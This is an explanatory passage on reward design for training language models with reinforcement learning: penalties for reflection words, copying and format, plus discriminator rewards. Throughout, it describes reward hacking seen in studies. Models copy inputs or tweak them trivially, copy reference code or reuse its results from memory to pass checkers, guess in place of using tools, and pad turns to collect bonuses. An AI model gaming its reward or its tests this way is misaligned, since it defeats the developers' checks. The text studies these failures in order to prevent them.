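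Some text is a fault only in certain tasks. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model trained for the software company JetBrains in two versions. The Thinking version reasons in a marked section before answering, and the Instruct version is supposed to answer directly. During an early run, the Instruct version began to reason inside its answers. One mathematics rollout contained "wait" five times in a short passage, along with a proposal to "check online".

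The developers added a penalty based on a list of words and phrases that often mark such reasoning, including "wait", "actually", "hmm" and "let me think". The penalty multiplies the reward of a correct rollout by a factor that shrinks in three steps as the count of these expressions rises. They limited it to responses where these words have no legitimate place, so the Thinking version could still use them on mathematics and reasoning problems. Without this limit, the penalty would discourage a model from checking its own work and would also lower the reward for a story in which a character says "wait".

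In mathematics rollouts from near the end of training, the average number of these words was 7.3 without the penalty and 0.6 with it. The rate fell from 0.75 to 0.21 per 1,000 characters. The count fell by 92 per cent and the rate by 72 per cent, so part of the improvement came from shorter responses. Dividing the count by the rate suggests that the average response shrank from nearly 10,000 characters to about 3,000.

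These figures are based on the same kind of word count as the penalty, so a model that had only replaced "wait" with "on second thoughts" would score just as well. The drop in length is better evidence of a real change, because replacing one phrase with another would not cut responses to a third of their length.

### Adding penalties as faults appear

All these checks require the designer to know the fault in advance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, Dynalize, that instead adds penalties during training in response to what the policy writes. It is for tasks with no checkable answer, where the main reward comes from a reward model. The researchers tested it on counselling replies and short stories.

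Every five training steps, a large language model called the proposer reads 32 recent rollouts, two from each of 16 groups. It also receives their scores, which of them the update would reinforce, and the penalties already in use. Its task is to find faults that the reward model appears to reward. For each fault, it writes a short name, a description that a judge can apply to a single response, and references to the rollouts that show it.

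The program accepts a penalty only if the proposer found the fault in at least two groups. A second check rejects any candidate that overlaps with an existing penalty, and at most one new penalty can enter at a time. From then on, a smaller model judges every rollout against the whole list, and each fault it finds costs 0.5:

reward = reward model score − 0.5 × number of faults

The program drops a penalty when none of the rollouts sampled at a step shows the fault. If the fault returns, the proposer can add the penalty again, as happened with excessive length in the stories at steps 25 and 45. Training continues while the proposer searches for faults, so the search doesn't delay it.

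At step 15 of the story training, the proposer added a penalty for garbled fragments, described as random non-English characters, malformed words or broken phrases in the middle of a sentence. The proposer had been instructed to report only faults in higher-scored responses, so the reward model had apparently given above-average scores to stories with such fragments. Although human preferences had shaped the reward model, it did not reliably penalise gibberish.

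At step 90, the proposer added a penalty for stories that repeat a line from the prompt as a refrain instead of developing the plot. A trigram count can't distinguish a good refrain from a lazy one. A judge model may be able to, but its scores are subjective, and it requires an extra model call for every rollout.

The table compares Dynalize with training on the reward model alone. Separate benchmarks scored quality from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories. The last two columns are averages over steps 150 to 200.

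| Task and reward | Best quality | Quality at the end | Reward model score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising while quality peaked and then fell. Quality rose higher and fell less when penalties were added. The proposer, GLM 5.2, also graded both benchmarks, which might have favoured Dynalize, but two other judges rescored the counselling conversations and found gaps at least as large.

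Many of the faults matter only because of how often they occur. Starting a reply with "Okay" is harmless, but without penalties about 60 per cent of counselling replies eventually started that way, and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The habits also spread to the reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The story prompts came from an online forum, and the share of reasoning that named it rose from 1 to 59 per cent.

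Penalties reduced these faults but did not eliminate them. At the end of training, counselling replies averaged fewer than two of the listed faults, compared with more than four without penalties. Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model itself by supplementing its original 30,000 comparisons with about 15,000 that favoured fault-free replies. The policy trained with the new version developed mostly different faults, and quality declined again.

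These results cover 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories, so they don't show how much the garble penalty contributed. They also don't show that timing matters, because the comparison is with no penalties at all. Applying the finished list from the first step might work just as well.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, add new criteria on a schedule instead, one every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight and the older ones share the rest. Human judges preferred the resulting model's stories to the original model's in 70.5 per cent of comparisons. However, the designer has to write the criteria beforehand, so an unexpected fault such as garbling is not penalised unless one of them covers it.

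### A discriminator trained on human text

Another approach doesn't require specifying the faults. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) train a second model, the discriminator, to estimate the probability that an output came from the human examples and not from the policy. The policy's reward is that probability if the output passes the task's own check, and 0 if it fails. The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, so it can learn to detect new habits in the policy's outputs as they develop.

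If a trait occurs in a share h of human texts and a share m of the policy's texts, an ideal discriminator that sees only this trait gives texts that have it a probability of

D = h / (h + m)

In one experiment, about 10 per cent of the human stories had an ominous tone. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only stories that a judge preferred to human ones, raised the model's rate to more than 50 per cent. A discriminator would give an ominous story a reward equal to the human rate divided by the sum of the human and model rates. That is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 when the model's rate is 50 per cent, and 0.5 when it matches the human rate of 10 per cent. A fault that never occurs in human text would receive 0. The discriminator can therefore discourage an overused habit without banning it, whereas a penalty on single outputs stays the same however common the habit becomes.

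In a program-repair test, this reward raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent and kept edits about as small as human ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning also raised accuracy, but the policy rewrote whole programs despite an instruction not to. In the story test, the share of stories that a judge preferred to human ones rose from 2 to 22 per cent. The ordinary reward did slightly better on that measure, but about 30 per cent of its stories were overwritten, compared with almost none for the other methods. Even at its strongest setting, a KL penalty left the stories less like human ones than the discriminator did.

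When the discriminator was given whole stories, it also relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down during training. Damani and colleagues solved this by giving it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone, written by another model. Training became steadier, but a description of the plot may well leave out a garbled sentence or a repeated paragraph. In the program-repair test, the discriminator received the finished code but not the reasoning, so it put no direct pressure on the reasoning to be readable. A designer who uses summaries or extracts still needs to run simple checks for garbled text on the full output, including any reasoning.

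A policy can also exploit this kind of reward by exaggerating traits that look human. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) limits this by capping the reward. A judge compares a human response with the model's and gives a score s from 1 to 7, where 7 means that the model's response seems much more likely to be the human one. The reward is (min(s, 5) − 1)/6, so scores above 5 earn no more than the 0.67 given for a 5.

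Compared with evolving penalties, a discriminator needs a large set of good examples (22,000 for program repair and 25,000 for stories). It can respond to a habit that nobody has described, but its scores come without explanations, so the reliance on length could go unnoticed. Dynalize produces a list that a developer can read and correct. Nobody has compared the two on the same task.

### Text that passes every check

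This invented answer to the train question contains none of the faults above:

```
The gap the timetable hides bites the minute count, so calendar
the journey duration figure: 155.
```

It has no repeated trigrams, it is all in English, and every word is in the dictionary. It is also grammatical, yet most readers would have to go over it twice. It combines four features that Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, measured in the output of 14 language models:

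- a clause with its linking word left out ("the gap the timetable hides");
- a thing as the subject of a verb that normally needs a living one ("the gap bites");
- a noun used as a verb ("calendar");
- a stack of three nouns ("journey duration figure").

They also measured the distance between grammatically related words and how often word pairs appeared that never occur in a reference collection of human text. Earlier studies have linked each of these features to greater reading effort.

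Clark and colleagues collected conversations, coding sessions and school essays from language models and compared them with film subtitles, posts on technical forums and essays by students. All nine of the stronger models, including several versions of Claude and GPT-5.6, used rare word sequences more often than people did, and more often made inanimate things the subjects of verbs like "bite". Most also put grammatically linked words further apart, stacked more nouns together and used more clauses without a linking word in conversation.

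The topic might explain some of these features, so the researchers also translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording. Most of the features became less frequent, so the models had used them where plainer wording would have made the same point. The effect on rare word sequences was small or absent in the weaker Llama models. Within the Olmo family, it was larger in the model trained to follow instructions than in the base model, and largest in the model trained to reason.

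The study counted features and did not test readers, so it doesn't show how much harder the text is to understand. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) comes closer to measuring effort by using a trained model to predict reading times for 496 human articles and for language models' rewrites of them. A designer could in principle use these predictions as a reward, but the policy would then be optimising against another imperfect model.

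Clark and colleagues suspect that training for correct answers in limited space favours dense wording. To test whether this could happen, they trained a small model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences, with a penalty for length. Each event had two correct wordings, usually one shorter than the other, such as a sentence with or without an optional "that". Without a KL penalty, any length penalty made the model omit "that" more than 98 per cent of the time, whereas people use both versions, depending on context. With a KL penalty, the shift was more gradual. The model also began to drop "that" in constructions it had not seen in training. Of four less closely related constructions, only one showed a similar shift, and only without the KL penalty.

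The experiment used one small model on an artificial task, so it can't show why the large models write as they do. But it suggests that the penalties above that count repeated trigrams or reflection words, which also tend to favour shorter output, may lead a policy to cut words that help the reader. Dense wording is not inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 had lower rates of the difficult features than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons.

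## Penalising output that copies the input

A copy of the input passes most of the checks described so far. It is fluent, it rarely loops, and it is in the right language unless the task is translation. When the task is to rewrite a text, a copy often scores well on the main reward too, so some designers add a penalty for copying.

### Why copies score well

Automatic metrics often score a rewritten text by its overlap with a human-written reference or its similarity to the input. *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Lapata, 2017) reports that 73 per cent of the words in one set of human simplifications were copied from the source, and 83 per cent in sets based on Wikipedia. Models trained on such data often repeated the source or made only trivial changes.

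Copying the input can also score well in paraphrase tasks. *SMCLM* (2025) scored unchanged input as if it were a paraphrase and found high overlap with the references in two common datasets. Measures of semantic similarity do not penalise copying either, because they give identical sentences the highest score.

Copying is also a safe way to summarise, since a sentence lifted from an article is usually true. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, point out that a naive way to make summaries more faithful is to copy more. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found this copying in models trained on people's choices between summaries. For online posts, the models copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time, and about 90 per cent of their summaries were accurate. For news articles, the figures were 98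 per cent and about 95 per cent. When the same training started from a model that had already learned from human summaries, the copying rates were only 6 per cent for posts and 30 per cent for articles.

### A penalty for exact copies

Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, used GRPO to train IberianLLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, to simplify sentences. Their reward is

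R = max(0, SARI/100 − copy penalty) × length factor

SARI is a score from 0 to 100 that compares the words an output adds, deletes and keeps with those in a reference simplification. The copy penalty is 0.5 if the output is identical to the source and the reference is not, and 0 otherwise. The exception is for sentences that are already simple, which a human editor may rightly leave unchanged. It probably made little difference in this study, because the researchers had removed pairs in which the source and the reference were nearly the same.

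The length factor is 1 if the output is at most five words longer than the reference. Beyond that, it is

length factor = exp(−4 × extra words / words in the reference)

With a 20-word reference, five extra words do not reduce the reward, six reduce it to 30 per cent and ten reduce it to 14 per cent. The researchers added this factor because IberianLLM often failed to stop writing, and the extra text often raised its SARI score.

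The copy penalty is easy to evade. In this invented group of four rollouts, the reference is about as long as the source, so the length factor is 1 for all four.

| Rollout | SARI/100 | Reward | Advantage without the copy penalty | Advantage with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.61 |
| Copy with one comma moved | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Poor simplification | 0.20 | 0.20 | −1.00 | 0.23 |
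| Poor simplification | 0.20 | 0.20 | −1.00 | 0.23 |

The verbatim copy loses its whole reward, but the copy with the moved comma keeps its reward of 0.30 and becomes the best rollout in the group. Training on many such groups would teach the policy to copy the input and move a comma.

Two things make this less likely in practice. If the other two rollouts scored 0.48, roughly the original model's average on one of the tests, both copies would be below average even without a penalty. The length factor also reduces the reward for near-copies when the reference is much shorter than the source. If a 25-word sentence has a 15-word reference, a near-copy has ten extra words and loses 93 per cent of its reward.

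The researchers trained three models, one each on the Catalan, Spanish and English versions of ASSET, and tested them all in Catalan. ASSET has 2,000 sentences, each with ten simplifications. The researchers also used 304 sentences from iDEM, a collection simplified by experts. The table gives average SARI scores.

| Model | ASSET | iDEM |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.75 | 43.31 |
| Trained on Catalan | 50.42 | 42.82 |
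| Trained on Spanish | 49.77 | 42.47 |
| Trained on English | 50.41 | 44.50 |

On iDEM, only the English-trained model was significantly better than the original, by 1.19 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 2.20). The ASSET gains are weaker evidence because the same source sentence could appear in both the training and test data with different references. SARI was also part of the reward, and it agrees poorly with human judgement.

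During training, the share of outputs that triggered the length penalty fell from almost 50 per cent to 5 per cent or less, which suggests that the penalty worked. Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues do not report how often the model copied before or after training, and they did not train a version without the copy penalty, so their results provide no evidence about that penalty's effect.

### Exact-match, threshold and graded penalties

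A designer can catch near-copies by measuring overlap, for example as the share of the output's trigrams that also occur in the source. A threshold penalty applies in full above a chosen overlap, while a graded penalty grows with the overlap. The next table compares both with the exact-match penalty on an invented source sentence, "The committee approved the budget on Tuesday after a long debate." The exact-match penalty is 0.5, the threshold penalty is 0.5 for an overlap above 80 per cent, and the graded penalty is 0.5 times the overlap. The overlap measure ignores punctuation and capitals.

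| Output | Overlap | Exact match | Threshold | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source, unchanged | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| The source with a comma after "Tuesday" | 100% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| The source with "passed" for "approved" | 67% | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| "The committee talked for a long time. On Tuesday it approved the budget." | 9% | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

An exact-match penalty almost never penalises good work, but a policy can avoid it with any edit. A threshold penalty requires more editing, though a policy can still learn to change just enough words to get below the limit. A graded penalty has no such limit, but it penalises every copied phrase, including those that were already the best available, and a policy can reduce the penalty by replacing plain words with odd ones.

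A designer could measure how much good human examples copy from their inputs and penalise only copying beyond that level. *Not too long do read* (2025) measured the share of new word sequences in one-sentence summaries of scientific papers and found that every language model it tested copied more from the abstracts than human writers did.

The rest of the reward may need changing too, because a term that rewards similarity to the input works against a copy penalty. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite English text so that translation programs would find it harder. At first, the reward for preserving the meaning kept rising as the rewrite became more similar to the original, and the model responded with minimal edits. The researchers then gave +0.5 to any rewrite with a similarity of at least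 0.70 and −0.5 to the rest, so that similarity above 0.70 earned nothing more. This delayed the model's collapse into repeated phrases but didn't prevent it, and they don't give figures for the earlier version. They used the model from step 2,000, because by step 3,500 the word pair "high high" occurred 1,965 times in its output.

*Unsupervised Paraphrasing via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Oymak and Hristidis, 2020) instead kept similarity in the reward and balanced it with separate terms for fluency and differences in wording.

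A decoder can also discourage copying without a reward. *On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes one that lowers the probability of every token in the source by an adjustable factor and adds almost no delay. Like a graded penalty, it also discourages copying names and numbers that should stay the same.

Some tasks require copying, and a general copy penalty would damage them:

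- In extraction, the answer is a passage or value from the input, and rewording it may make it wrong.
- A quotation has to match its source exactly.
- In code editing, most of the program should stay as it is. Damani and colleagues' program-repair model already rewrote whole programs when its reward covered only correctness, and a copy penalty would encourage that.

Even translation sometimes requires copying from the input. In *Towards one-shot learning for rare-word translation with external experts* (2018), the input includes suggested translations of rare words, and the reward encourages the model to copy them. Anyone training a model on several tasks at once therefore needs to set the copy penalty separately for each task.

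### Copying in translation

A translation that repeats its source is in the wrong language, so a language check can catch it without measuring overlap. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had no reference translations, so in *Mending the Holes* they took their main reward from a quality-estimation model, which scores a translation against the source alone. They needed a language check because this model gave a perfect score to a source sentence repeated word for word.

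They trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a multilingual translation model, with three versions of the reward. The table shows spBLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, averaged over translations from seven source languages.

| Reward | Output in the wrong language | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.67% | 15.73 |
| Quality score only | 92.43% | 1.47 |
| Quality score and language check | 3.96% | 12.38 |
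| Quality score, language check and word matching | 4.44% | 18.11 |

The wrong-language figures include output in a third language, so they don't measure how much of the failure was copying. The language check gives any output in the wrong language the lowest possible quality score, −25. Word matching rewards translations whose words correspond to those in the source, which discourages additions and omissions. However, a copied word matches itself very well, so this term also encouraged translations with source words mixed in. The researchers therefore used another language detector to find and mask such passages before computing the word-matching score.

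Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Translation with Thought* when they rewarded only meaning. The reward stayed high while BLEU, another measure of overlap with the reference, fell rapidly. They attribute this to vague paraphrases and copied source words, although they did not count the copies. When they added BLEU to the reward, the two measures rose together. This suits translation because a copied source shares few words with a reference in another language. In paraphrase, the source and reference share more words, so adding BLEU could reward copying.

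### When penalties add up

Adding more penalties can lead to copying. *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) describes this in a prototype that trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to write social media posts about news articles. The reward typically ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 and was higher for posts that resembled successful past posts.

In the first run, the model wrote varied posts for about 80 steps. After step 100, all eight rollouts for an article were identical, consisting of its title and a link. The existing penalty was for echoing the whole prompt, so it did not catch this partial copy. Krishnan and Evans say the model had learned that identical answers produce no update and are therefore safe. That explanation is doubtful, because a group that produces no update can't reinforce any behaviour. The sample rewards they print average 0.36 both in the varied phase and as the posts began to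 converge, so the model may have lost no reward by becoming uniform and then had no signal to change back.

They added a penalty for similar rollouts. The model then began to repeat phrases within a post, so they added repetition penalties too. They also penalised suspicious patterns and empty responses, and by their account the penalties could total −0.85. The model then began to echo its prompt, and later the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompanied every example.

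Training can favour echoing even when echoing has its own penalty. Suppose an original post scores 0.4 half the time and −0.85 the other half, when it triggers several penalties. Its average score is −0.225. If an echo always scores −0.2, echoing is the better strategy. Reducing all the penalties by 70 per cent raises the averages to about 0.07 for original posts and −0.06 for echoes, so training favours original posts again.

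Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60 to 75 per cent and changed the system prompt from a formal description of the task to a direct command to write a post. They recommend that the penalties total no more than half the typical positive reward. Their figures are inconsistent, since they give −0.85 as the maximum total penalty both before and after the cut. That total also exceeds their recommended limit, even for the highest typical reward. Their results come from one prototype with a very small model, and they did not test the two fixes separately.

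### Copied reference code

Copying can also earn a high reward in programming, where the checker runs the output. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. Each prompt contained a working reference version written with PyTorch, a standard library, and the model had to replace the library's operations with faster code of its own. A kernel that gave wrong results scored 0, and a correct one scored

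score = 0.3 + reference time / kernel time

A copy of the reference is correct and runs at the same speed, so it scores 1.3. Few kernels written without copying could match that. Even the final trained model's best kernel from eight successive attempts averaged only 0.40 times the reference speed on new tasks, counting failures as zero.

In early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers often found such copies. Some outputs called the PyTorch operation directly. Others wrapped a broken kernel in an error handler that fell back on PyTorch, or defined a class that inherited everything from the reference. Because genuine attempts at a kernel usually failed, the copies were probably the only rollouts with a positive reward, and comparing rollouts within the group strongly reinforced them.

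The researchers switched to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, and gave zero reward to code that contained PyTorch's neural-network functions, the keywords for error handling, or `pass`, the Python keyword for an empty block. On tasks that combined several operations, the model still copied in part, rewriting the simple operations but leaving the computationally heavy one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch. The researchers then made the check stricter, giving zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators.

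These checks detect things the task forbids, so moving a comma or renaming a variable does not evade them. They can also reject legitimate code, since error handling and `pass` have ordinary uses. The ban on neural-network functions must have had exceptions, because the prompt allowed some parts of the neural-network library for storing parameters, and a successful kernel in the paper uses them.

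A program can also copy the reference's results without copying its code. In the original test setup, the reference ran first, and the new kernel could receive the same block of memory with the correct results still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the output could therefore pass. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the new kernel before the reference.

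## Combining a format reward with an accuracy reward

The policy learns from a single number, so a designer who scores both the answer and its form has to combine the two scores. Let A be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let F be 1 for a valid format and 0 for an invalid one, and let w be the weight of format. The main options are:

| Rule | Formula | Right, valid | Right, invalid | Wrong, valid | Wrong, invalid |
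|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two | A + wF | 1 + w | 1 | w | 0 |
| Count format only if the answer is right | A + wAF | 1 + w | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Count accuracy only if the format is valid | A × F | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave format to the environment | A | 1 | does not arise | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero added the format reward to the accuracy reward with w = 1. A gated reward instead makes one part conditional on another. For example, Mellum 2 penalized reflection words only in correct rollouts. GDPO can also make an easy reward conditional on a harder one. Leaving format to the environment suits tasks in which the model acts through a program, such as a search tool, because a malformed command fails and the model never submits an answer.

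Rewarding format only when the answer is correct can have little effect. If the answer extractor needs the format to find the answer, an output in the wrong format is never marked correct. Every output marked correct then scores 1 + w and everything else scores 0, which is just the accuracy reward multiplied by a constant. The format term only matters for parts of the format that the extractor doesn't use, such as tags around the reasoning.

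A strict extractor counts accuracy only when the format is valid. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends one that requires exactly one boxed answer and otherwise returns nothing, because an extractor that searches the text for a likely number will reward "answer-shaped noise". The drawback is that a sound solution gets no reward if its answer is never boxed. In one of Verma's evaluations, a model used up its 512 tokens on reasoning, and a lenient extractor then picked up an intermediate number. When the limit was 2,048 tokens, the model's separate reasoning mode was off and only boxed answers counted, the trained model scored 90.5 per cent and the original 89.5 per cent.

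Some rewards subtract a format penalty but floor the total at zero. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives an example for a mathematics problem whose answer is 117. A final box containing 117 earns 1.0, a box containing the near miss 118 earns 0.6, and other outputs earn partial credit for their steps. An output that doesn't end with a box loses 0.5. Taken literally, this gives 0.5 to a solution that boxes 117 and then adds a closing remark, which is less than the 0.6 for a solution that ends with 118 in a box. The floor also removes differences between weak outputs, since an output with 0.4 of partial credit and an output with none both score 0 if they lack a box.

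### When guessing pays

The earlier choice between working at length and guessing involved only added rewards, but a similar example can compare all the rules. Suppose a model can answer questions either by using a tool or by guessing. When it uses the tool, its output is valid 60 per cent of the time and right 30 per cent of the time. When it guesses, its output is always valid and is right 10 per cent of the time. If every right answer is also valid, the average rewards are:

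| Rule | Format weight | Tool use | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Added | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Added | 1 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Format only if right | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Format only if right | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy only if valid, or format left to the environment | none | 0.30 | 0.10 |

With added rewards, guessing wins once the format weight exceeds 0.5. In general, the break-even weight is

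w = (difference in accuracy) / (difference in validity) = (0.30 − 0.10) / (1.00 − 0.60) = 0.5

If the format reward applies only to right answers, tool use gets three times as much reward as guessing, whatever the weight on format. If the checker can also find right answers in invalid outputs, tool use still gets more than guessing at any format weight, provided that at least 10 per cent of its outputs are both right and valid.

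The formula suggests why equal weights did no obvious harm to R1-Zero. Long reasoning probably made the tags no harder to write, so the difference in validity was close to zero and the break-even weight was very high. Adding a format reward is risky when the better strategy is also more likely to break the format.

Keeping w below 1 ensures that a right answer always outranks a wrong one. Bin Tarek and Beheshti's medical reward has this property, since a right answer in the right format keeps at least 0.2 even after both penalties, while a wrong answer earns at most 0. But the better strategy can still earn less on average. With w = 0.6 in the tool example, a right but invalid output earns 1 and a wrong but valid one earns 0.6, yet guessing still averages 0.70 and tool use 0.66.

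Replacing the bonus with a penalty of the same size makes no difference. Subtracting c for invalid output gives A − c(1 − F), which equals A + cF − c. This is the reward with the bonus, minus a constant that doesn't affect which strategy scores higher. A penalty above 0.5 therefore favours guessing, just as a bonus above 0.5 does.

### A video model that stopped looking

He, Qu and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *FrameThinker* with a model that answers questions about long videos. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles text and images. The model first receives a few frames from across the video. Over several turns, it can then request more frames from a chosen stretch, look up the frame number for a given time, or answer. They taught it to write these commands through supervised fine-tuning on 2,392 examples, then used GRPO to teach it when to use them.

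He and colleagues first included a format reward, and the model learned to avoid the commands. The training curve shows actions declining rapidly early in the run. They attribute this decline to the size of the format reward, which they describe as comparable to the accuracy reward. Answering immediately, even at random, was a safe way to earn the format reward, whereas each command risked a format error and a total reward of zero.

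Several of the paper's example questions have six options, so a random guess would be right about 17 per cent of the time. With both weights at 1, guessing would earn an average reward of 1.17. If the commands made 40 per cent of outputs invalid, a policy that used them would need to be right 57 per cent of the time to match this. The finished model from the same set of experiments reached 56.1 per cent on the paper's benchmark, Video-Holmes, so a model at the start of training had little chance of earning more reward by using the commands than by guessing.

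He et al. dropped the format reward. Instead, the environment ends the attempt when the model issues an invalid command, which forfeits the accuracy reward. The score on Video-Holmes rose from 27.8 per cent for the original model to 56.1 per cent with the whole method, so the gain does not measure the effect of dropping the format reward alone.

They also tried rewarding the commands directly. A bonus of 0.2 for looking up a frame number at least once, whether or not the answer was right, made training collapse. In one example, the model looked up the same time three times, filled its reasoning with variations on "I need to first", and then guessed. A similar bonus for requesting frames led it to pack several requests into one turn. He and colleagues explain that the bonus was easier to earn than a right answer. This accounts for why the model neglected the question, but not for why it repeated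 the lookup, since it could earn the lookup bonus only once per attempt.

Giving the bonus only for right answers stopped the collapse, but the model still used commands pointlessly on questions it got right. For example, it would name one stretch of video in its reasoning and request another. The researchers therefore added a second rule that sets the whole reward to zero if the model repeats a command exactly, ignores a frame number it has just looked up, or requests something other than what it proposed in its reasoning. This improved accuracy as well as consistency.

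Requiring a correct answer does not fix a bonus that rewards the wrong behavior. He et al. also tried adding 0.2 to the reward for each extra turn, up to 0.6. Training collapsed at around step 270 when the bonus was unconditional, and at around step 170 when it required a correct answer. A possible reason is that a correct answer earned 1.6 after three extra turns but 1.0 if given immediately, so the conditional bonus still rewarded padding on questions the model could already answer.

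### Why hard problems invite hacking

Many rewards for checkable tasks have three levels: α for a right answer, β for a wrong answer in the right format, and γ for anything else. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, analyse this scheme on the assumption that every right answer is also in the right format. The reward can then be split into two terms and a constant:

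reward = (α − β) × A + (β − γ) × F + γ

The gap between α and β is the extra reward for a right answer, and the gap between β and γ is the extra reward for a valid format. Zhou and colleagues show that training shifts the policy towards both reasoning that tends to precede right answers and reasoning that tends to precede valid ones. The strength of each shift is the extra reward multiplied by how often the policy already earns it. On a hard problem with an easy format, right answers are rare and valid ones are common, so the format term dominates.

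This effect can be large. In the tool example, suppose that on harder questions both strategies are right a tenth as often but remain just as likely to be valid. The last column applies Zhou and colleagues' proposed correction, assuming a policy that uses each strategy half the time.

| Questions | Tool use right | Guessing right | Break-even format weight | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
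| Easier | 30% | 10% | 0.5 | 2 |
| Harder | 3% | 1% | 0.05 | 2 |

A format weight of 0.2 therefore favours the tool on easier questions and guessing on harder ones. A training set usually contains both kinds of question, so average accuracy may rise while the model learns to guess on the problems that most need the tool. This happens only if the two strategies differ in how often their output is valid, because otherwise the format term adds the same average reward to each.

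A negative score for a wrong answer in the right format (β) can still reward format if it is higher than the score for the wrong format (γ). Zhou and colleagues point out that only the gaps between scores matter. Scores of 1, −0.5 and −1 train the policy in the same way as 2, 0.5 and 0, which give 0.5 for format. Lowering β while keeping γ fixed helps because it reduces the reward for format and increases the reward for accuracy. Setting β equal to γ removes the format reward altogether.

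Their correction divides each term by the policy's current success rate:

reward = (α − β) × A / P(right) + (β − γ) × F / P(valid)

The policy is right 2 per cent of the time on the harder questions and 20 per cent of the time on the easier ones, so the reward for a right answer is multiplied by 50 on the harder questions and by 5 on the easier ones. The advantage of tool use in the accuracy term is then the same for both (0.02/0.02 and 0.20/0.20), and the break-even weight is also the same.

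In practice, the success rates have to be estimated from the rollouts, and small groups give poor estimates. With eight rollouts and a true rate of 2 per cent, 85 per cent of groups contain no right answer, so the accuracy term contributes nothing in those groups. When a group has one right answer, the estimated rate is 12.5 per cent and the factor is 8 instead of 50. On average, the correction then raises the break-even weight on the harder questions from 0.05 to only about 0.3. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that more rollouts give better estimates. They derive the correction, but their experiments test a different training method.

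### A search agent and its gate

The usual symptom of this problem is a format reward that climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays at zero. Verma says this is the most common complaint in the online threads the book surveys, often from people who suspect a bug. Verma advises multiplying the format term by correctness instead of adding the two.

The book's main case is an agent that answers questions by searching for information. Its accuracy reward was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference. The first version of the full reward added four other terms:

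reward = F1 + behaviour

behaviour = grounding − cost − redundancy − malformed calls

Each term in the second line had its own weight. The grounding term measured how much of the answer appeared in the retrieved passages, the cost term counted searches, and the redundancy term penalised similar queries. Only the last term is strictly a format penalty, but all four affected the reward whether or not the answer was right.

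| Training step | Training score | Exact answers on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | rising | about 26.8% |
| 1,000 | about 0.50 | about 19.9% |
| 1,302 | collapse | bad |

At step 1,000, grounding had reached about 88 per cent and the agent made about one search per question. This suggests that the agent had learned to search little, although Verma writes that it had learned to "search a lot". An agent that searches once is penalised little for searching, repeats no queries and has few chances to write a malformed call, so these penalties may have discouraged searching in the way that the format reward discouraged FrameThinker's commands. At step 1,302, the agent's outputs grew long enough to hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

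The repair made the behaviour terms depend on F1:

reward = F1 + gate × behaviour

gate = F1 / (1 + e^(−F1))

The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. This invented pair of outputs shows the effect:

| Output | F1 | Behaviour | Added reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor answer, tidy search | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Better answer, untidy search | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

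The added reward prefers the poor answer and the gated reward prefers the better one.

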